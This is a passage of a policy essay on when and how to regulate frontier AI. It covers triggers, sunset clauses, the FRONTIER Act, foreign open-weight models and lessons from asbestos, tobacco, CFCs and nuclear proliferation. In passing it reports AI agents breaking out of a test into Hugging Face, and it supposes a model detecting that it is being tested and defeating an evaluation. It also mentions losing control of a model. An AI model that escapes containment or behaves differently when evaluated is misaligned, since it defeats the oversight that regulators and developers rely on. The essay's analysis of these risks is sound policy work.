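Legislators can shorten the delay by deciding in advance what will happen when evidence of danger appears. A conditional trigger sets off a chosen response automatically, and a standby power lets an official act without requiring it. A sunset clause ends a rule or an order on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Under the FRONTIER Act, which uses all three, the evaluator must report a grave risk within 72 hours, the Secretary may then issue an order, and every order expires.

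A trigger has to specify what counts as the event, who decides that it has occurred, what must happen next and when the duty ends. For example, a law could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights if a government laboratory found that the model doubled beginners' odds of making a virus. The ban would end when a second laboratory confirmed that new safeguards worked. But a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would miss an effect of that size about two times in three. The trigger could also fail if the model detected that it was being tested.

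A law that takes effect after a triggering event is also weak if that event is poorly chosen. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, although the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties are broader. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm, and one of those three is losing control of a model. The government would therefore hear about many problems early, but it could halt a model only when the risk was catastrophic.

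Triggers can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not lower it. Because training compute is an unreliable guide to ability, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that EU law has a lower threshold and lets regulators designate smaller models directly.

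Who judges the evidence matters as much as which test is used. Bullock expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Licensing reduces that danger, but the FRONTIER Act still leaves the final decision to a Secretary who serves the president. If the president thinks catastrophic AI risk is a hoax, the Secretary may not act on an evaluator's warning. An automatic halt would remove this risk, though it would also stop harmless models after false alarms. A sensible compromise would be an automatic halt of a few weeks, during which officials would have to decide whether to extend it.

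Sunset clauses make a mistaken rule easier to remove, because its supporters must win a vote to keep it. In the earlier worked example, being able to repeal a rule greatly strengthened the case for adopting it early. But a useful rule can also lapse because Congress is deadlocked. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's orders last 90 days, so a new Secretary could let one expire by doing nothing, even though the dangerous model is no safer than before.

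Powers also take time to set up. If the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, became law on 2 January 2027, the department would have until July to write rules for licensing evaluators, and developers would have until January 2028 to publish their safety plans. Those deadlines fall 15 and 21 months after the Mythos announcement. The bill would override state laws immediately, so for up to a year some developers might have no state or federal duty to disclose their plans. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. The Secretary could, however, use the emergency power from the first day.

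### Would a faster law have been better?

Evidence changed people's positions in 2026. In February the White House would not accept a state disclosure law, but by June it wanted government experts to test models before release. Amodei moved from supporting disclosure to supporting binding rules. Two members of Congress from opposing parties wrote a bill that would let the government halt a model's development. People who favour waiting can reasonably say that policymakers were learning from the evidence.

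They can also say that a hasty law would have been worse. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. Trahan's latest version would keep the stricter state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's October draft would make people safer than no law at all. If Congress had passed either text in a panic, the companies that benefited might have spent years resisting changes to it.

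This argument is strongest against laws that are hard to correct. A narrow standby power with a sunset clause would have carried much less of that risk, and Congress could have improved it as the evidence grew. The June export restrictions suggest that such a power can work within days once officials decide to use it. Most of the delay came from disagreements about state laws, a president's hostility and the congressional calendar, which did not improve the evidence about AI.

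The record covers less than a year since Mythos, in one country with a president unusually hostile to AI regulation, so it cannot show how every government would behave. But the case for waiting depends on legislators acting quickly even when the politics are difficult. On cyber risk, the US government produced a voluntary review in about four months, but after nearly eight months it still had no binding federal safety standard.

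That was probably too slow to keep advanced hacking abilities in a few hands. Counting from April, the lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in cyber attack and defence would have ended in October or November, though this does not prove that any open-weight model equals Mythos. Even if Congress had passed a law in May, American officials would have had little power to stop the publication of GLM-5.3, the model that produced the Firefox attacks, because its developer is in China.

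## Why might a law fail to stop someone determined to build?

The most familiar reason a law fails to bind a builder is that the builder is in another country, as GLM-5.3's developer is. A builder may also work in secret, treat the penalty as a business cost, or be the state that is supposed to enforce the law. These problems call for different remedies. For example, inspectors might find a hidden laboratory, but they would not help against a foreign one that works openly.

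### Abroad, hidden, undeterred or in charge

In American politics, the determined builder people have in mind is nearly always Chinese. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports an argument from August 2026 over Amodei's support for regulation. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in long lines for approval, and that this would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Similarly, in September, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Speaker Johnson said that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate (*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, WYSO, 2026).

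In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He did not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement. At most, he hoped that denying them chips would slow them by a few years, so that democracies could build more carefully and still stay ahead.

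Amodei's doubt and Sacks's objection are different claims. Amodei thought a halt in the democracies would not prevent powerful AI. Sacks thinks even a testing requirement would leave the United States worse off than no rule. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Amodei did, because a rule that has no effect in China may still make American models safer with tolerable drawbacks.

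Even people who want a ban take seriously the risk that someone will build in secret. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. They make verification a key part of it because neither side would trust the other to comply. A domestic company could also evade the law by registering one model and secretly training another.

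Other builders work openly and accept the penalty. At Anthropic's revenue in August 2026, a $10 million fine would equal about 80 minutes of sales. Even with a $20 billion fine, a company that expected to gain $5 billion by breaking a rule would come out ahead on average if its chance of getting caught was below one in four. Amodei's January essay comes closest to this version of the argument. He could imagine AI and related companies taking in about $3 trillion a year, and he called AI such a "glittering prize" that people would struggle to restrain it at all.

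Governments can respond to this builder, unlike the others, by raising the penalty or ordering the company to stop. Lawsuits may deter it too. When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission, adding that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right about that exposure, companies within reach of American courts already have a strong reason to be careful.

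The builder may be the government. No domestic authority can easily fine or shut down a project that the head of state wants, and legislators can exempt such a project from the start. Kahn says the United States might exempt models built for national security from safety rules, though he thinks this is probably a bad idea. The law would then bind civilian companies while the military or its contractors built the systems most likely to be used as weapons.

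### The many-builders problem

The counterargument does not require most builders to be determined, because one may be enough. Suppose there are n builders who could each make a certain dangerous system, and that each independently goes ahead with probability p. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten builders decide independently and each has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With 100 such builders, it is above 99%. This is the main mathematical argument against relying on everyone's restraint, and it gets stronger as the cost of building falls and more groups can afford to try.

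The same formula also shows what an imperfect rule can achieve. When builders differ in how likely they are to hold back, the chance that they all do is the product of their separate chances.

| Builders and their chances of going ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| Ten at 5% | 40% |
| Ten at 2.5% | 22% |
| Three at 5% | 14% |
| Two at 5%, and eight whom a rule has brought down to 1% | 17% |
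| Nine at 5% and one at 50% | 68% |
| The same, after a rule stops the nine completely | 50% |
| Any number, if one is certain to go ahead | 100% |

A rule that halves everyone's willingness to build, or that leaves two of ten builders untouched, still removes about half the risk. It achieves much less if one builder outside its reach is very likely to go ahead, and nothing if that builder is certain to. People who say that regulation is futile therefore need evidence about the most determined builder in particular.

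Real builders read the same research and react to the same accidents, so their decisions are not independent. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be only 5%. The formula can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

A company that expects a rival to go ahead has a reason to go ahead as well, so one reckless builder makes the others more likely to build. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is a situation in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. OpenAI's Leo Gao concluded that survival requires companies to coordinate. A rule that binds several rivals at once reduces each one's reason to hurry, which no company can achieve by holding back alone.

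Builders also copy each other. In a joint report of November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both Republicans, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to the chairs, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. If so, a rule that slowed American developers or made them guard their models better might also slow the Chinese companies that learn from them, though China would not stop.

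### Foreign models that domestic rules leave in use

The chairs' report also describes how a foreign builder's products spread through a country whose laws do not bind the builder. Their committees spent seven months investigating three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The models are popular because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured by amount of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

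Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. American officials therefore cannot control this use by blocking sales or payments. They also cannot measure it well, because nobody has to report running a downloaded model.

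Lawmakers can regulate a model's users instead of its builder. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that in October the US government disclosed an order banning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the systems of civilian federal agencies, and that committee chairs want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contracts. The chairs would also keep these models out of sensitive work in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The Trump administration is considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Cursor told the committees that it may phase the models out, although no law requires it to.

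A law can change what Airbnb and Cursor do, because they have offices, customers and lawyers, but it has much less effect on a criminal. The chairs cite South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A South Korean ban on using that model would probably not have stopped someone who was already breaking the law, though it would have allowed an additional charge.

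The chairs also report that in September an American developer compared Claude Mythos Preview with the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, and found that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattacks at a similar level. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier, so keeping it private gave defenders about five months before a model with similar cyberattack capability was openly available. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, but still built and published the model.

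Uren calls the report's account of the risks to American companies "a bit handwavy" because the chairs warn of problems that ordinary security tests might miss, which could be true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks them. The criticism is fair where the chairs discuss hidden flaws in the models that companies use, but it does not apply to the danger from attackers, who benefit when a model works as intended.

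The chairs compare this to Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months. The chairs are describing a builder outside American control, but their main complaint is that the government responded too late.

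### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Sacks's argument assumes that China will regulate AI less than the United States. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, replies that China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world for four years, and that its companies largely caught up during that time. Since 2023, developers of generative AI for the public have had to register their models and test them before release with thousands of politically or socially sensitive questions. A model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them. By comparison, the tests Trump ordered in June are voluntary and take place 30 days before release. He had cancelled an earlier draft of the order that set 90 days, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

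China's rules made some companies wait months for approval and led others to give up on generative AI. Sheehan attributes China's progress mostly to researchers, money and computing power, not to regulation. He argues that these matter much more than policy, so a country can regulate AI and still compete.

This refutes the claim that any regulation loses the race, but Sacks may still be right that China will not copy American limits on dangerous capabilities. Most of the Chinese rules that Sheehan describes deal with censorship, labels on AI-generated content, psychological harm and jobs. A government can strictly control what a chatbot says about politics and still let a company publish a model that is good at hacking, as Zhipu did.

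How much would such limits cost? Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a rough estimate. Alexander puts the American lead in total compute at about ten to one. He guesses that the tests required by recent safety bills would cost a developer $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the true figure closer to 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. If rules add 2% to the cost of training, a lead of 10 to 1 becomes:

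10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Even if Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten, and the rules add 20%, the American lead is still more than eight to one. Decisions about selling chips to China matter far more. Alexander cites projections in which allowing direct sales of advanced chips would shrink that lead to about two to one. He points out that Sacks, who warns that safety rules would help China, has also worked to loosen export controls on chips.

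Alexander's estimate covers mild rules on developers. He concedes that much stricter ones could slow the United States substantially, and that rules on the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI could do more harm, because China hopes to win by applying AI widely. His ratio also doesn't account for delays. A mandatory 30-day test before release would use up a quarter of the four-month lag Epoch AI measured between the best closed and open-weight models, and a 90-day test three-quarters. In practice the loss would be smaller, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the last one. But in a race measured in months, delays matter more than a tenfold lead in compute suggests.

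Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country does not gain security by giving up safety rules. For it to do so, he says, its lead would have to last, the rules would have to slow innovation considerably, and the lead would have to make the country safer overall. He rejects all three conditions. As evidence that a lead would not last, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. American companies have since regained some ground, according to Sheehan, but Zhipu's model suggests that such gains do not last long. Abiri's case that safety rules do not slow innovation considerably is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental rules, and AI may be different.

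The third condition matters most. If both countries drop their safeguards to keep up, each may be exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems that either of them has made possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a country without safety rules has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone, and that good rules cut this to 5%. The chance of at least one disaster is then 36% if neither country has rules and about 10% if both have good ones.

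If only one country has rules, the chance of a disaster is 24%, so in this example regulating lowers the risk even when the rival refuses. That benefit would disappear if the rival responded by racing more recklessly and its own chance of causing a disaster rose from 20% to about 33%. The example also counts only shared disasters. Sacks and Trump fear that China will dominate the world if it gets the most powerful AI first, and someone who thinks that outcome nearly as bad as a disaster could reasonably accept more risk to prevent it. Their argument then depends on how much a given rule would shrink the US lead, and testing and disclosure rules appear to shrink it only a little.

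### Does "someone will build it anyway" make a rule pointless?

The inference is sometimes sound. Suppose Congress forbade American developers to publish the weights of any model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3 from its Chinese developer, so the ban would do almost nothing to stop them. It would also push American companies that want an open-weight model towards Chinese ones.

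Suppose Congress required developers to keep their AI agents securely contained during tests. Better containment at OpenAI could have prevented its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of what Chinese companies were building in July. A rule to prevent accidents protects people from the builders it binds, even if other builders are careless. The same is true of rules against harms that add up, such as fraud.

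The argument that a law is useless because someone will build the system anyway holds only if a builder beyond the law's reach is close to certain to go ahead, and would produce something about as dangerous at about the same time. The law must also have no influence on that builder, and no purpose other than preventing the system from being built. Saying that someone will build it "anyway" assumes most of this without stating it. A foreign company that depends on copying American models might build a weaker system, or build it later, though how much a delay is worth is a separate question.

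When competing companies each believe that the others will build anyway, they can help make that belief true by building so as not to fall behind, unless a binding rule or an agreement that each side can check changes what they expect of each other.

In January, Amodei treated authoritarian countries as certain to go ahead with building AI. In late July he signed a statement asking the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). By September he wanted coordinated standards among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He may still doubt that China would agree, but negotiating is worthwhile only if there is some chance that it would.

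## What do earlier technologies show about late rules and determined builders?

Both arguments can be tested against history. Governments have often waited for proof of harm. Rival states have agreed to limit dangerous technologies, and some builders have broken those limits. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two European Environment Agency volumes of case studies on hazards to health and the environment. The first, from 2001, examined whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent the harm.

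### Asbestos and tobacco

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody refuted her report or acted on it. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles, and by 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

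Good evidence that asbestos harmed workers came in 1930, when a British government study of 363 workers found that 66% of those employed for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules a year later. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who installed asbestos, who were often in greater danger. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

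Evidence that asbestos causes cancer took longer to emerge. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with 20 years of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a usually fatal cancer that appears about 40 years after exposure. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999. The United States took 126 years to act on Deane's warning, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

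A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. It would also have saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace campaigns for stricter rules, so the figures may be high.

Asbestos was hard to regulate partly because its diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. In 1906 a doctor who had treated an asbestos worker told a government inquiry that factories now took more care with dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. Defenders of asbestos could say the same in every later decade, because the people who were ill by then had breathed the dustier air of earlier years. Evidence about AI also describes past conditions, though the delay is much shorter. When Hong and colleagues published their biology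 trial, developers could reply that the tested models were out of date, though newer models were likely to be more dangerous.

Most of the delay in regulating tobacco came after the evidence of harm. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* lists several studies from the 1930s that linked smoking to cancer or early death. Five papers in 1950 made the case much stronger. In one, only 0.3% of 647 lung cancer patients were non-smokers. A British government committee accepted in 1953 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General followed in 1964. American law required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971.

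The tobacco industry worked to prolong doubt about the harms of smoking. In 1954 it hired a public relations firm to question the link between smoking and cancer without quite denying it, and it later did the same for second-hand smoke. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting describe a plan to recruit scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". The US Environmental Protection Agency received 107 comments on its draft report on second-hand smoke. Of these, 69 called the conclusions invalid, and people with ties to the industry submitted 49 of those. The agency published the report in 1992, but the industry successfully challenged it in court on procedural grounds.

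| Hazard | Early warning | Strong evidence | First binding rule against the harm | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 to 1964 for cancers | 1931 | Full ban, 1999 |
| Smoking in the United States | 1930s | 1950 | Warning labels, 1966 | Ban on broadcast advertising, 1971 |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | 1974 | 1985 to 1987 | US ban in spray cans, 1977 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

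With tobacco and asbestos, proof of harm came after millions of people had been exposed, which supports the first premise of the lateness argument. The two cases only partly support the second premise, that options disappear. Smoking fell from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 12% in 2022, so late measures can still work when people can quit and new generations can avoid starting. Asbestos is harder to undo, because it stays in buildings and nobody can remove the fibres from a worker's lungs.

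Both cases also suggest that governments may not regulate effectively even when they have good evidence of harm. Britain regulated asbestos within a year of getting such evidence but barely enforced the rules. The United States had good evidence on smoking for 16 years before it required even a warning label.

### How often do early warnings prove false?

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for false alarms rather than warnings that later proved right. They checked 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation or unfounded scares against the available scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

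| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu programme |

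Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of the study labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of a cause. Some labels do look doubtful. The list counts the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk and genetically modified organisms as unsettled, while most food safety authorities consider both safe in the forms they have approved.

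The result depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. Among the cases Hansen and Tickner considered settled, real risks outnumber false alarms by seven to one. But if regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and every one proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. Even under that extreme assumption, many of the critics' own examples would be real dangers.

The study cannot show how often early regulation is mistaken, because its cases came from critics' lists and not from a random sample of rules. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false alarms are rare because regulators work hard to avoid them. If so, governments that acted on weaker evidence would raise more false alarms, and the past rate would be a poor guide to how often AI rules based on early test results would be mistaken.

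Acting on a false alarm can also kill people. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One scientific adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long once people fell ill.

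The pandemic never came. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine before December, when the government suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Six of those patients died. The syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people. The government later faced over 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

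The adviser had in effect proposed a conditional trigger, under which officials would prepare immediately and act when a specified sign appeared. This would have avoided most of the harm, but officials were not persuaded because they doubted they could act quickly enough once the sign appeared. A conditional trigger for AI would face the same objection, so officials would have to prepare and practise the response beforehand.

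### Did caution hold back nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the most disputed of the 88 cases. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades. Critics of precaution argue that the lack of new reactors made the country more dependent on fossil fuels. If they are right, many people died as a result, because air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting accidents.

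Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline started before the accident, mostly for economic reasons. By September 1974, 57 of the 191 plants that utilities had planned or started were cancelled or at least a year behind schedule. Fourteen months later, utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had raised the cost of borrowing, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

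These dates show that Three Mile Island did not cause the first wave of delays, but they do not rule out regulation as a cause. Safety rules can make a plant more expensive, especially when they change halfway through construction. Hansen and Tickner also count the high price of nuclear electricity among the concerns that critics ignored, but a high price is a reason for a company not to build a plant, not for a government to stop it.

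The regulation of cured meat was a less burdensome kind of caution. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism, could also form chemicals that cause cancer. The government still allowed nitrites but required bacon producers to use less and to add an ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Nearly all bacon met the new standard within a year of close monitoring. The average level of nitrite left in cured meat later fell by four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism. Regulators could do this because they knew which reaction caused the problem, whereas AI developers often don't know why a model misbehaves.

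### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer is the most useful case for this dispute because governments faced uncertain science in the 1970s and a secret violation 40 years later. Joe Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, described the earlier period for the European Environment Agency in 2001.

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The gases do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. Farman thinks a risk assessment in 1965 would have found no grounds for concern. But CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where the ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

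In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that sunlight would break CFCs apart in the stratosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The American producer Du Pont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health, then denied until 1986 that such evidence existed.

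The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1977, and Canada, Norway and Sweden did the same. The US law required a "reasonable expectation" of harm, not conclusive proof. Farman calls this wave of measures the first and last clear use of the precautionary principle in the ozone story. In 1980 the European Community froze its CFC production capacity, which had little effect because most plants were running well below capacity. It also cut the use of CFCs in spray cans, but manufacturers soon used more of them in foam.

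The American share of world production of the two main CFCs fell from 46% in 1974 to 28% in 1985. By then the United States was refusing to do more alone. Models predicted only small losses of ozone, and in March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research and monitoring but not to any cuts.

Two months later, Farman and two colleagues reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen far more than any model had predicted. NASA confirmed it in October, and an expedition in 1986 found much evidence that chemical reactions were the cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to cut their use of CFCs by about half over the next decade.

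When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they knew that the ozone hole was real and that the chemistry was plausible, and they had strong but incomplete evidence that CFCs had caused it. Research aircraft had just flown into the hole, but the results were not yet public. Scientists did not reach a consensus on the main questions until about 1989. Nobody had counted extra skin cancers, which take 30 to 40 years to develop. Governments therefore acted after large damage to the atmosphere but before proven damage to people.

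The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, called the Montreal Protocol an application of the precautionary principle. Farman thought that events had overtaken the negotiators, and in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* he credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Governments had waited 13 years to act after scientists hypothesized that CFCs deplete ozone, and the hole appeared over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives. A similar loss over Europe would have done much more harm.

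The first version of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, was too weak. Even with the amendments of 1990 and 1992, it did not guarantee that chlorine in the atmosphere would ever return to its level of the late 1970s. Changes in 1995 made a return likely, and after further amendments in 1997 scientists expected it between 2050 and 2060. The treaty worked because governments reviewed it regularly and kept tightening it, so an inadequate early rule did not block a better one.

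CFC makers also had substitutes to sell. Thirteen groups of companies made about 75% of the world's CFCs, and they were content to close old plants if they had time to profit from the substitutes. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. By the end of 1999 their fund had spent more than $1 billion and had approved $150 million to close CFC production in China and $82 million for India. Farman objected that this encouraged companies to replace one gas with another when they could often have used much less. Some of the substitutes also damage ozone, while others are powerful greenhouse gases that governments later had to restrict too.

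### The secret return of CFC-11

The treaty ended nearly all CFC production worldwide by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking, but total emissions should have kept falling. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had gone up. Rigby explains in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that atmospheric measurements revealed the problem, because from 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before. The increase in emissions was about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

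Scientists compared each rise in CFC-11 at measuring stations in South Korea and Japan with the winds that had brought the air, and used computer models to trace the source. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global increase, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The region also emitted more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which are involved in making CFC-11, suggesting new production there and not just leaks from old products. In 2018 investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11.

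China stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. Scientists never located the source of the remaining 40% or so of the increase.

The violation did limited damage. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist quoted by the Associated Press (2018), called it "rogue production" and warned that it would threaten the recovery of the ozone layer if it continued. EFCTC, a European group representing makers of related gases, replied that the extra emissions added only about 1% to chlorine in the stratosphere. The group had an interest in playing down the problem, but the scale of past emissions supports its claim. Six years at 13,000 tonnes a year would release 78,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Companies released about 23 million tonnes of CFCs in the second half of the twentieth century, roughly 300 times as much.

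Enforcement remains incomplete. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the treaty banned most uses that release it into the air. Some of these emissions may be legal, because companies are still allowed to use the chemical to make other products. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* notes that regulators do not limit this use because they assume almost none of the chemical escapes.

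The producers who made CFC-11 in defiance of a worldwide ban were determined builders on a small scale, and outsiders did not find out for about five years. That delay was tolerable because every producer's gas mixed into the same slowly changing atmosphere, so a small violation did little damage.

### How many states that wanted the bomb got it?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility, 17 that started a weapons programme and ten that obtained usable weapons. Those ten are today's nine and South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs.

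Both sides can use these figures. Two-thirds of the countries that considered building nuclear weapons never got them, which suggests that control is possible. But more than half of the countries that started a programme succeeded, so control seems to work poorly against a determined state.

Determined builders can change their minds, however. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes, and it had leverage because both depended on American military protection. Sweden stopped by its own choice, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after negotiations with the United States and Britain. In the earlier formula for many builders, policy lowered the chance that each would go ahead, even though inspections had not made building impossible.

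The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. Six states got the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty, and four have in the 56 years since. The treaty does not explain all of this slowdown, since alliances, cost and the end of the Cold War also mattered.

Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan later brought home designs for uranium enrichment equipment from his work in the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the programme, but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and American leaders needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya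 and North Korea.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Inspectors found in 1992 that its account of its nuclear material did not match their measurements. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its known reactors but collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not prevent five more tests by 2017.

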